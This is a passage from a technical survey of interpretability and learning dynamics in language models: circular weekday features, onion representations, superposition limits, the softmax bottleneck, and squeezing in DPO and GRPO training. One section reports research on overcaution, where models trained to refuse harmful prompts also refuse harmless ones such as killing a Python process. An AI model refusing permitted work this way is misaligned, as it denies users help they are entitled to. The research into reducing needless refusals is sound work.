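Yao and colleagues see the dispute between Park and Golechha as a question of which inner product supports the orthogonality claim. The causal inner product passes one of their tests, since its value is the same for every choice of A. But the value is just as stable for made-up categories like "bleggs" and "rubes", so this stability can't show that a right angle reflects anything the model has learned.

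## Concepts that are not single directions

Park and colleagues' theory covers concepts with two values, such as male and female. The days of the week form a cycle of seven, so the step from one day to the next can't be a constant offset. If each step added the same vector v, seven steps from *Monday* would end at *Monday* plus 7v. Seven steps have to end at *Monday*, so v would be zero.

Whether such a case refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction that Lewis Smith drew in 2024. In the strong version, every feature that a neural network uses is a direction. In the weak version, some features are. (A feature here is anything about the input that a network might represent, such as a token's position.)

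A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it claims only that some features are directions, so anyone can dismiss a counterexample as one of the other features. It is also not very informative. A direction for gender makes the weak version true, but doesn't tell us whether truthfulness has a direction, or whether gender will have one in the next model.

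### Days and months in circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension, excluding those that merely combine simpler features. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with separate directions for different dog breeds. A circle cannot be split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

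Researchers used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states down into directions, grouped the directions that had high cosine similarity, and examined the part of the hidden states that each group accounts for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

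Engels and colleagues then checked whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. In Mistral and Llama, they replaced a day's position on the circle with that of another day, and set the rest of the hidden state at that token to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did.

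This is good evidence against the claim that every feature has one dimension. But a circle still lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of the space, and Engels and colleagues agree that it is "linear" in that sense.

It is less clear that the points between two days mean anything. In Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on Monday" gave a hidden state slightly closer to Sunday's, and "very late on Monday" one slightly closer to Tuesday's, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for this in Llama 3.1 8B:

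- Clock times moved a day's hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", moved it about as far.
- Pushing the hidden state halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour, such as a train's departure time, by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane, which they took from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.
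- When a prompt was undecided between two days, the hidden state moved towards the center of the circle and mostly stayed in line with one of the days, instead of settling between them.

So the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues don't assume that continuous properties such as color also behave like separate states. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), in whose work a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but didn't use the circle in its computation.

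### Why co-occurrence produces curves

Karkada and colleagues explain the circles with the same theory that predicts word vectors from the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart the months are in the year. Word counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well.

A smaller example with four seasons shows why a circle follows. Suppose the table's entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighboring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

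| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **spring** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **summer** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **autumn** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always waves. For example, multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for winter, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, −0.8 for summer and 0 for autumn. This is the original pattern times 0.8, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. With these two patterns as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), four points on a circle. A constant pattern has a higher eigenvalue, 2, but gives every season the same coordinate. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.4.

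For twelve months, the coordinates of month number t, apart from the constant one, are

a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …

The first pair completes one cycle per year, the second pair two, and so on. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the amplitudes a₁, a₂, … shrink as the frequency rises. The two strongest coordinates therefore form a circle, and the others add ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, also with ripples.

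A linear probe can still recover a position from such a curve. Suppose a century's years lie on an arc at the points (cos θ, sin θ), with θ rising from −60 to 60 degrees. The second coordinate rises steadily from −0.87 to 0.87, so a probe with weights (0, 1) puts the years in the right order. Adding coordinates with higher frequencies makes the probe's estimate more accurate, much as adding waves to a Fourier series brings it closer to a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that with r coordinates, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for a quantity like time and 1/√r for positions on a map.

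A linear probe can succeed even when the vectors for a concept lie on a curve, so its success doesn't show that the concept lies along a straight line. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes can recover latitude, longitude and dates from a model's hidden states, and Lee and colleagues list this as evidence of linear representation. If the vectors for years lie on a curve, repeatedly adding a fixed vector to one of them would eventually move it off the curve.

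The circle of months, like the gender offsets, remains when the most obvious evidence for it is removed. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table, and vectors of 1,000 numbers still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out *May*, which is also a verb.) Many other words, such as *ski* and *beach*, are seasonal, and how often each month appears with them indicates its place in the year. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not.

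Language models seem to represent numbers by combining a line with a circle. According to the survey, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found numbers on a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B when the models added two-digit numbers. A spiral advances along one direction while rotating in a plane, so the advance could represent a number's size, and the rotation could represent a property that repeats, such as the last digit.

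### Storing a token's position as a size

Small recurrent networks provide a more radical counterexample. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and then repeat them in order. The networks had to store the whole sequence in one hidden state. The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions, and large networks worked this way. The smallest networks instead used the same directions for every position and stored later tokens with smaller magnitudes.

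Suppose token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the network stores the second token at a tenth of its size. The four possible sequences then have these hidden states:

- AA = (1.1, 0)
- AB = (1, 0.1)
- BA = (0.1, 1)
- BB = (0, 1.1)

All four points lie on one straight line, and their second tokens, in order along it, are A, B, A, B. No threshold separates the sequences that end in A from those that end in B, so no linear probe can read the second token. The network can still recover it in two steps. For (1, 0.1), it identifies A from the larger coordinate, then subtracts (1, 0) to leave (0, 0.1), which identifies B as the second token. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

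They tested each explanation by editing the hidden state to replace one or more tokens, and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence:

| How the edit assumes the network stores tokens | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighboring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
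| Same directions, different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The evidence is that the linear edits fail completely on the two smallest networks, even though these networks repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly. As a control, Csordás and colleagues showed that the linear method works on equally small networks that don't receive their own output as input, and so can't peel off the layers. The last row alone would be weak evidence, because that edit also works on large networks that have separate directions.

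These networks are tiny, and the method suits a task that requires the tokens in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might also have to compress many features into few dimensions, but they didn't test this.

### How many features fit

Thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 directions, but a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 at right angles. Many more fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

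Suppose there are m features, and a text has feature i to the degree zᵢ, between −1 and 1. If the hidden state is the sum z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where each feature has its own vector, then a probe bᵢ for feature i reads

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

If ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is 1, the first term is the one we want, and the rest is interference from other features. If at most k features are active at once and every other ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is smaller than ε/k, the interference stays below ε. Random directions satisfy this when the dimension d is proportional to k² log m for a fixed ε. Garg and colleagues also proved that no choice of vectors can do much better, because d must be at least proportional to (k² / log k) log(m/k).

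The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions required doubles when the number of features is squared, and quadruples when twice as many features are active at once. By the formula in the proof, about 3,540 dimensions are enough for a million features if at most four are active at once and errors of up to 0.5 are acceptable. With eight active, about 14,100 dimensions are enough. These guarantees cover the worst combination of features, and in most texts much of the interference would cancel out.

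If the decoder can be nonlinear, d only needs to be proportional to k log(m/k). Storing features as directions is therefore a weaker requirement than reading them with linear probes, although the literature often treats the two as equivalent.

The proof also shows that feature directions don't have to be orthogonal to each other, because each probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions. For example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probes b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1) read both features perfectly. The feature directions are guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal to each other only if the vectors and probes all have lengths close to 1. Lack of space is not a strong argument against language models storing features linearly, though none of this shows that they do.

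### Categories and subcategories

Animals are a category without a natural opposite, so the follow-up paper on hierarchies by Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2025) gives each category its own vector instead of relying on counterfactual pairs. Steering from *bird* to *fish* should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the next word is an animal at all. In their framework, this means that the vector for birds is the vector for animals plus a refinement at right angles to it:

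⟨bird − animal, animal⟩ = 0

The near-right angles they found in Gemma 2B fit this equation. To see why critics call such angles largely automatic, let a category's vector be the average of its members' vectors, which simplifies the paper's method. Suppose the model knows four animals, and their vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). These contain no information about which animals are similar. If we label the first two as birds, then

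- animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- bird = (½, ½, 0, 0)
- bird − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The dot product of the last vector with *animal* is exactly zero. It would be zero for any two animals we chose, because the result depends only on the birds being among the animals, which is how we set up the example. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space behave much like these four.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* provides better evidence that models encode hierarchies. It starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, occur together more often. In the tree's simplest form, *organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree, swapping the plant and animal branches leaves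 the table of co-occurrences unchanged. One of the table's strongest patterns therefore separates plants from animals, with opposite signs on the two branches. Weaker patterns separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

The paper tested this prediction on many small trees from WordNet. The strongest patterns matched the theory much better than they did when the words were shuffled, both in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, with or without whitening. Vectors built from the theoretical co-occurrences alone also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues had found. A model can therefore show this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

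Unembeddings cover only single tokens, which excludes most names. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) instead studied the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map between the hidden states of items (such as *Osaka*) and those of their parents (*Japan*), then used the map to derive a direction for each parent. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The directions identified the right parent for 53% to 98% of the test items, depending on the model and the kind of hierarchy. The hierarchical information was linear, but it occupied roughly 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions rather than a single direction.

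*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes building categories from simpler directions. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold, and a category is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. Birds of prey have all the attributes of birds and some extra ones, so their region lies inside the region for birds.

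### Relations that depend on frequency

Some relations are linear only if their word pairs are common in the training data. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear map, Wh + b, could turn the hidden state h of a subject into that of the related object in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A constant offset is the special case where W leaves h unchanged. The map worked for relations whose pairs often occur together, such as country and capital, and failed for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

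Hernandez and colleagues had observed in 2024 that models learn both kinds of relation well, but that only some relations fit a linear map. A model can therefore know who runs a company without storing the answer linearly, so the failures don't mean that the models lacked the facts. It is still unknown whether frequency causes the linear structure or only accompanies it.

### Making the hypothesis testable

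Lee and colleagues recommend naming the model, layer and data. Doing so makes the hypothesis refutable if each test covers only one feature. The result can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

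The survey also distinguishes between information that the hidden states contain and information that the model uses. The hidden states contain information about a feature if a linear map can predict the feature from them with an error below a chosen limit. The model uses that information if changing that part of the hidden state changes the output as a real change in the feature would. Sakata and colleagues found a large gap between the two in Qwen3 14B. Their directions identified the right parent for 80% of the animals and other organisms, but editing the hidden states along those directions made the model favor a different parent in only 12% of cases.

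The theory covers only the last layer, but in experiments on features as varied as sentiment, political perspective and refusal, linear directions tend to work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, linear probes and steering worked best at the 15th layer. The non-linear cases in the survey, such as the number spirals, come most often from the last layer. One possible reason is that the last hidden state only has to determine the next token, which a property like political perspective rarely does by itself.

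The log-odds between any two tokens are exactly linear in the last hidden state *h*, whatever shape a concept has. Suppose the unembeddings of the seven days lay evenly spaced in order on a circle of radius 1. Moving *h* one unit towards *Monday* would raise the logit of *Monday* by 1 and those of *Sunday* and *Tuesday* by 0.62, and lower those of *Thursday* and *Friday* by 0.90. The neighboring days would become more likely relative to the distant ones, even though no single direction represents "the next day".

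## How one training step moves probability between tokens

In the weekday example, moving h towards *Monday* changed the logits of the seven days by different amounts. Each day's probability also depends on the softmax's denominator, which changes when any logit changes.

### The first-order rule

The log probability of token z after text x is

log P(z | x) = ⟨W_z, h⟩ − log Σ_v exp⟨W_v, h⟩

If h moves by a small amount Δh, the first term changes by ⟨W_z, Δh⟩. The second changes by ⟨W̄, Δh⟩, where W̄ is the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by their current probabilities:

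W̄ = Σ_v P(v | x) W_v

Subtracting gives the first-order rule:

Δ log P(z | x) ≈ ⟨W_z − W̄, Δh⟩

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the weighted average. This rule is approximate because W̄ shifts as the probabilities change, but the error shrinks with the square of the step size. It applies to any small movement of h, including one caused by adding a steering vector.

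Because W̄ depends on the text, the same movement can raise a token's probability in one place and lower it in another. If *Paris* has nearly all the probability, W̄ is very close to the vector of *Paris*, and other tokens gain probability only if their vectors lie further than that of *Paris* in the direction of the movement.

### Training on one token

In ordinary supervised training, each step makes the correct next token, y, more likely. By the first-order rule, log P(y | x) rises fastest if h moves in the direction W_y − W̄. Gradient descent with a learning rate η therefore gives Δh = η(W_y − W̄), and every token z changes by

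Δ log P(z | x) ≈ η⟨W_z − W̄, W_y − W̄⟩

This account simplifies training by treating h as directly adjustable. Training actually adjusts the weights of the layers that compute h, which can change the size or direction of h's movement. Razin and colleagues make the same simplification, called the unconstrained features model, in their analysis of preference training.

Token y always gains probability, because the dot product of W_y − W̄ with itself is positive. Any other token k also gains if the angle between W_k − W̄ and W_y − W̄ is less than 90 degrees, and loses if it is greater.

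Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, *Yes* at (2, 0), *No* at (−2, 0) and *Never* at (−3, 1), with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted average is W̄ = (−0.9, 0.1). Relative to it, *No* is at (−1.1, −0.1), *Never* at (−2.1, 0.9) and *Yes* at (2.9, −0.1). A supervised step on *No* moves h in the direction (−1.1, −0.1), and the dot products give the changes in log probability, in units of η:

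- *No*: 1.21 + 0.01 = +1.22
- *Never*: 2.31 − 0.09 = +2.22
- *Yes*: −3.19 + 0.01 = −3.18

Training on *No* raises the probability of *Never* by a larger proportion than that of *No* itself, because *Never* lies further out on the same side. Calculated exactly with η = 0.1, the probability of *No* rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and that of *Never* from 0.10 to 0.12, while that of *Yes* falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

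These side effects depend on ordinary dot products, so Park and colleagues' matrix A affects what the model learns next even though it leaves every output unchanged. In the earlier example, *king* is at (0, 0), *queen* at (1, 0), *roi* at (1, 1) and *reine* at (2, 1). If h is (0, 0), all four are equally likely, and a supervised step on *queen* raises the log probabilities of *queen* and *king* by 0.25η each and lowers those of both French words by the same amount. If A first moves the four words to the corners of a square, the outputs before the step are the same, but the step raises the log probability of *queen* by 0.5η, lowers that of *roi* by 0.5η and doesn't change those of *king* and *reine*.

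### Updating the unembeddings

The same training step also changes the output layer. Gradient descent adds η(1 − P(y | x))h to the unembedding of y and subtracts ηP(z | x)h from that of every other token z. After the same text, this raises the logit of y by η|h|²(1 − P(y | x)) and lowers the logit of each other token z by η|h|²P(z | x). For a given η, these changes depend only on the length of h and the current probabilities, not on the directions of the unembeddings.

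In the example, the hidden state that gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 is about (−0.17, −1.97), so |h|² is 3.89. After subtracting the weighted average, the step on *No* changes the log probabilities as follows, again in units of η:

| Part of the model updated | *No* | *Never* | *Yes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | +1.22 | +2.22 | −3.18 |
| Unembeddings | +1.01 | −0.93 | −1.71 |
| Both | +2.23 | +1.29 | −4.89 |

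Updating the unembeddings makes *Never* less likely, while moving the hidden state makes it more likely. The second effect is larger here, but in a real model the balance depends on the length of h and how strongly the lower layers respond.

The model also uses the new unembeddings after every other text. If another text has the hidden state h′, its logit for *No* changes by η⟨h, h′⟩(1 − P(No | x)), with ⟨h, h′⟩ in place of |h|². This logit rises if the two hidden states are less than 90 degrees apart, stays the same if they are orthogonal, and falls if they are more than 90 degrees apart.

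### Effects on other texts

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, combine all these effects in one formula. If training on token y after text x changes the predictions after text x′, the changes in all the log probabilities are approximately

Δ log P(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

- G lists the gap between the model's probabilities and the target. In the example it is −0.4 for *No*, 0.1 for *Never* and 0.3 for *Yes*.
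- K is a square table with one row and one column per token. It measures how far a push on each logit after x carries over to each logit after x′. (Researchers call it the empirical neural tangent kernel.)
- A subtracts the probability-weighted average, as W̄ does in the first-order rule.

K has two parts, one from each kind of update. When x′ is the same text as x and training can adjust h directly, moving the hidden state adds ⟨W_z, W_v⟩ to the entry for each pair of tokens z and v, and updating the unembeddings adds |h|² to each diagonal entry. In a full network, updating the lower layers to move h for one text also moves it for other texts.

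Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its predictions for dissimilar pictures. They assume that the relative strength of such influences stays fairly stable during training, and they checked this assumption for digits and for language models.

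The same spillover may explain why chat models refuse harmless requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", also exceeded 20%. K was particularly large between the two kinds of prompt, and it stayed large throughout training. (To keep the calculation manageable, they looked only at the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.)

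Lu and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the size of K has an upper limit that depends on how similar the two prompts' hidden states are at a middle layer. They therefore trained the models to separate these hidden states before teaching them to refuse, and report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety. The proof alone would not guarantee fewer refusals, because lowering that limit doesn't necessarily lower K.

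### More tokens than dimensions

Moving h cannot produce most patterns of logit changes across the vocabulary, because h has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, h has 16,384 dimensions and there are 128,000 logits.

Suppose we add *Maybe* to the example at (0, 0), halfway between *Yes* and *No*. Its log probability is always the average of theirs. Raising the log probabilities of both *Yes* and *No* by some amount therefore raises that of *Maybe* by the same amount, and no hidden state can make *Maybe* more likely than both. Grivas and colleagues found in 2022 that tokens that can never be the most likely are possible in theory but rare in real language models.

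Yang and colleagues described the general limit, the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. A model's logits can be arranged in a table with one row for each text and one column for each token. The rank of this table is at most d, the number of dimensions, and the rank of the matching table of log probabilities is at most d + 1. If the true log probabilities of language form a table with rank above d + 1, the model can't match them exactly, however good its other layers are.

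Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that this affects how a model learns more than what it can predict. Two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the correct probability after every text. If the unembeddings are distinct points on a circle and h points toward the desired token's unembedding, lengthening h from zero raises that token's probability from 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, to almost 1. They also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends this beyond the most likely token.

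During training, the loss gives a gradient for every logit, but the hidden state receives only the combination W_y − W̄. Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit gradient is discarded in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. The discarded part had 95–99% of the length of the full gradient, and the cosine between the remaining part and the full gradient was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

Updating the unembeddings avoids this loss for a single text, because it changes the logits exactly in proportion to −G. But all texts share the same unembeddings, so over many texts the two updates together can change the table of logits only by a table of rank at most 2d, while the desired change has a rank close to V.

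Godey and Artzi calculated which tokens the remaining part of the gradient favors in GPT-2 models for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the target was *May*, it also favored other months, which would fit the sentence, and spelling variants of *May*. But it also favored *Might*, *Must* and *Shall*, which are related to the verb *may*, and *Mayhem* and *Maya*, which only look similar. When the target was *Wayne*, the favored tokens included *Rooney*, *Bruce* and *Detroit*. A token has the same unembedding vector for all its meanings, so a training step toward the month *May* also favors tokens related to the verb.

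No hidden state could have produced the discarded changes, so a large discarded part doesn't prove that training suffers. Better evidence comes from comparing models with identical transformer layers but output layers of different rank. The model with a rank of 4,096 needed 700 million tokens of text to reach the loss that the model with a rank of 32 reached after 11 billion. The benefit shrinks at higher ranks. Raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 increased the weighted average of the benchmark scores by only 0.55 points.

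Godey and Artzi also trained small models on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one token. Models with 576 dimensions learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 tokens they failed at every learning rate tested, even though a solution exists. Each token also appeared less often in training as the vocabulary grew, falling from about 40,000 occurrences to about 300, so the bottleneck may not be the only cause. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) leaves the limits on both prediction and learning in place, and adds a second way of predicting tokens that is less affected by them.

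### Pushing a token down

Some kinds of training make an unwanted token less likely, as preference training does with dispreferred responses. The simplest method is to reverse the sign of a supervised step. For the hidden state, this reverses the sign of every change. In the example, pushing down *Never* moves h in the direction (2.1, −0.9), away from *Never* and towards *Yes*:

| Part of the model updated | *No* | *Never* | *Yes* |
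|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | −2.22 | −5.22 | +6.18 |
| Unembeddings | +0.93 | −4.90 | −0.23 |
| Both | −1.29 | −10.12 | +5.95 |

The change in the hidden state makes *Yes* more likely, because *Yes* is on the opposite side from *Never*. The change in the unembeddings instead raises the probability of *No*, the most likely token, and slightly lowers that of *Yes*.

Ren and Sutherland call this movement of probability towards already likely tokens the squeezing effect. They proved that if h stays fixed and training updates only the unembeddings, pushing down a token y always raises the probability of the most likely other token. The logit of each other token z rises by η|h|²P(z | x), so the most likely one gets the largest increase. Ren (2025) explains this intuitively in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A token becomes less likely if its own logit falls or if the softmax's denominator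 grows, and raising the most likely token's logit makes the denominator grow fastest.

For small steps, the change for any token z other than y is

Δ log P(z | x) ≈ η|h|² [P(z | x) + P(y | x) − S]

where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. A token gains only if its probability is above S − P(y | x). Three consequences match the trends that Ren and Sutherland describe:

- If all tokens are equally likely, S equals P(y | x), and all the other tokens gain equally.
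- If one token has a probability of 0.9, S is at least 0.81, and usually every other token loses.
- The less likely y already is, the higher the threshold, so fewer tokens gain.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and training pushes down a fifth whose probability is almost zero. The sum of the squared probabilities, S, is 0.42, so only the most likely token has a probability above S and gains. In units of η|h|², its log probability rises by 0.18, while those of the other three fall by 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32. The fifth token had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the gain comes from these three, which the training step wasn't meant to suppress. The push doesn't weaken as the fifth token becomes less likely, because its logit falls in proportion to 1 − P(y | x), which is then close to 1.

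Ren and Sutherland checked this with a simple classifier that had 50 classes and fixed inputs to its output layer. When they pushed down the most likely class, its lost probability went mainly to the other likely classes. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, nearly all the probability went to the most likely class, and even the other likely classes lost much of theirs.

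The proof doesn't cover movements of the hidden state, which raised *Yes* rather than *No* in the example. The effect on the unembeddings also cancels if the same step pushes another token up equally strongly after the same text. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether squeezing dominates in a real language model.

In Ren and Sutherland's preference training experiments with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, the log probability of every kind of response they tracked eventually fell. But in one run, the log probability of the most likely token at each position, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63. They looked up the most likely token anew at each measurement, so anything that concentrates probability would cause such a rise, not only squeezing.

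A more specific test was based on the prediction that squeezing is worst for unlikely tokens. Researchers first trained a model on both the preferred and dispreferred responses, so that the dispreferred ones were no longer unlikely when preference training began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. After four passes through the data in preference training, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the standard model's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. For models that process both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", which are unwanted answers the model has already learned to reject.

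### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Researchers have since looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

Squeezing should be milder when a model trains on its own answers than when it trains on answers from elsewhere. The model would generate a token with a probability of 0.00001 only about once in 100,000 tries, so training rarely pushes such a token down. Pushing tokens down can still do harm, though. According to Ren's summary of a 2025 study by Deng and colleagues, incorrect answers often contain correct steps, and penalizing the tokens in those steps can make it harder for training to raise the probability of correct answers. Exempting the most harmful cases from the penalty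 improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also limits how many problems a model can learn to solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured the share of problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition that it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This share didn't rise steadily with more training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 training questions. They attribute this to probability concentrating on answers the model already favored. However, rewarding correct answers can also concentrate probability, and the measurement doesn't separate that effect from squeezing.

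Their remedy alternates GRPO with supervised training on the model's own answers, especially incorrect ones that had a low probability. Like Ren and Sutherland's preliminary training on dispreferred responses, it makes unwanted answers more likely before further training lowers their probability. On another competition, BRUMO, the remedy raised the share of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 53% to 63%. BRUMO has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of three.

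## When preference training lowers the preferred answer

Each step of preference training pushes the preferred answer up and the dispreferred answer down. In the example with *Yes*, *No* and *Never*, suppose a developer wants the model to answer *No* rather than *Never*. Moving the hidden state to make *No* more likely raises the log probability of *No* by 1.22η, but moving it to make *Never* less likely lowers the log probability of *No* by 2.22η. Together, the two pushes lower *No* by 1.00η, even though it is the preferred answer. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), allows this because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers.

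### What the DPO loss rewards

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt, two responses, and a label from a person or another model that marks the better response. The older approach trains a separate reward model to predict these labels, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip both steps.

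They assume that each response has a reward r, and that people prefer response y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻). Reinforcement learning would maximize the reward while penalizing changes from a reference model, usually the model before preference training. If β is the strength of this penalty, the ideal model satisfies

P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

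r(x, y) = β log [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in r⁺ − r⁻. The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x)] − β log [P_ref(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Training reduces this loss by raising the log-odds of y⁺ over y⁻ above their value in the reference model. The loss doesn't depend on how likely the two responses are in absolute terms. Suppose the reference model gives *No* a probability of 0.6 and *Never* 0.1. One trained model gives them 0.7 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.07 and 0.005. The odds are 14 to 1 in both trained models, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.652 for each, even though the second model gives some other answer 92.5% of the time.

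If the data compared every pair of possible responses, the gaps would determine all the probabilities, because probabilities have to sum to 1. A dataset with only two responses per prompt doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the gradient of the loss as having one part that makes the preferred response more likely and another that makes the dispreferred response less likely. Each description is correct for its own part, but both parts change the same weights. Let a be the gradient of log P(y⁺ | x) and b the gradient of log P(y⁻ | x). A small training step moves the weights in the direction a − b, so log P(y⁺ | x) changes in proportion to

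⟨a, a − b⟩ = |a|² − ⟨a, b⟩

The preferred response loses probability if ⟨a, b⟩ is larger than |a|². This requires b to be longer than a and to point in a broadly similar direction. Either way, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens by an amount proportional to |a − b|².

The loss also does little to stop such a fall. The steps shrink as the gap grows, but with β = 0.1 they reach half their initial size only after the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ have grown about 59,000-fold.

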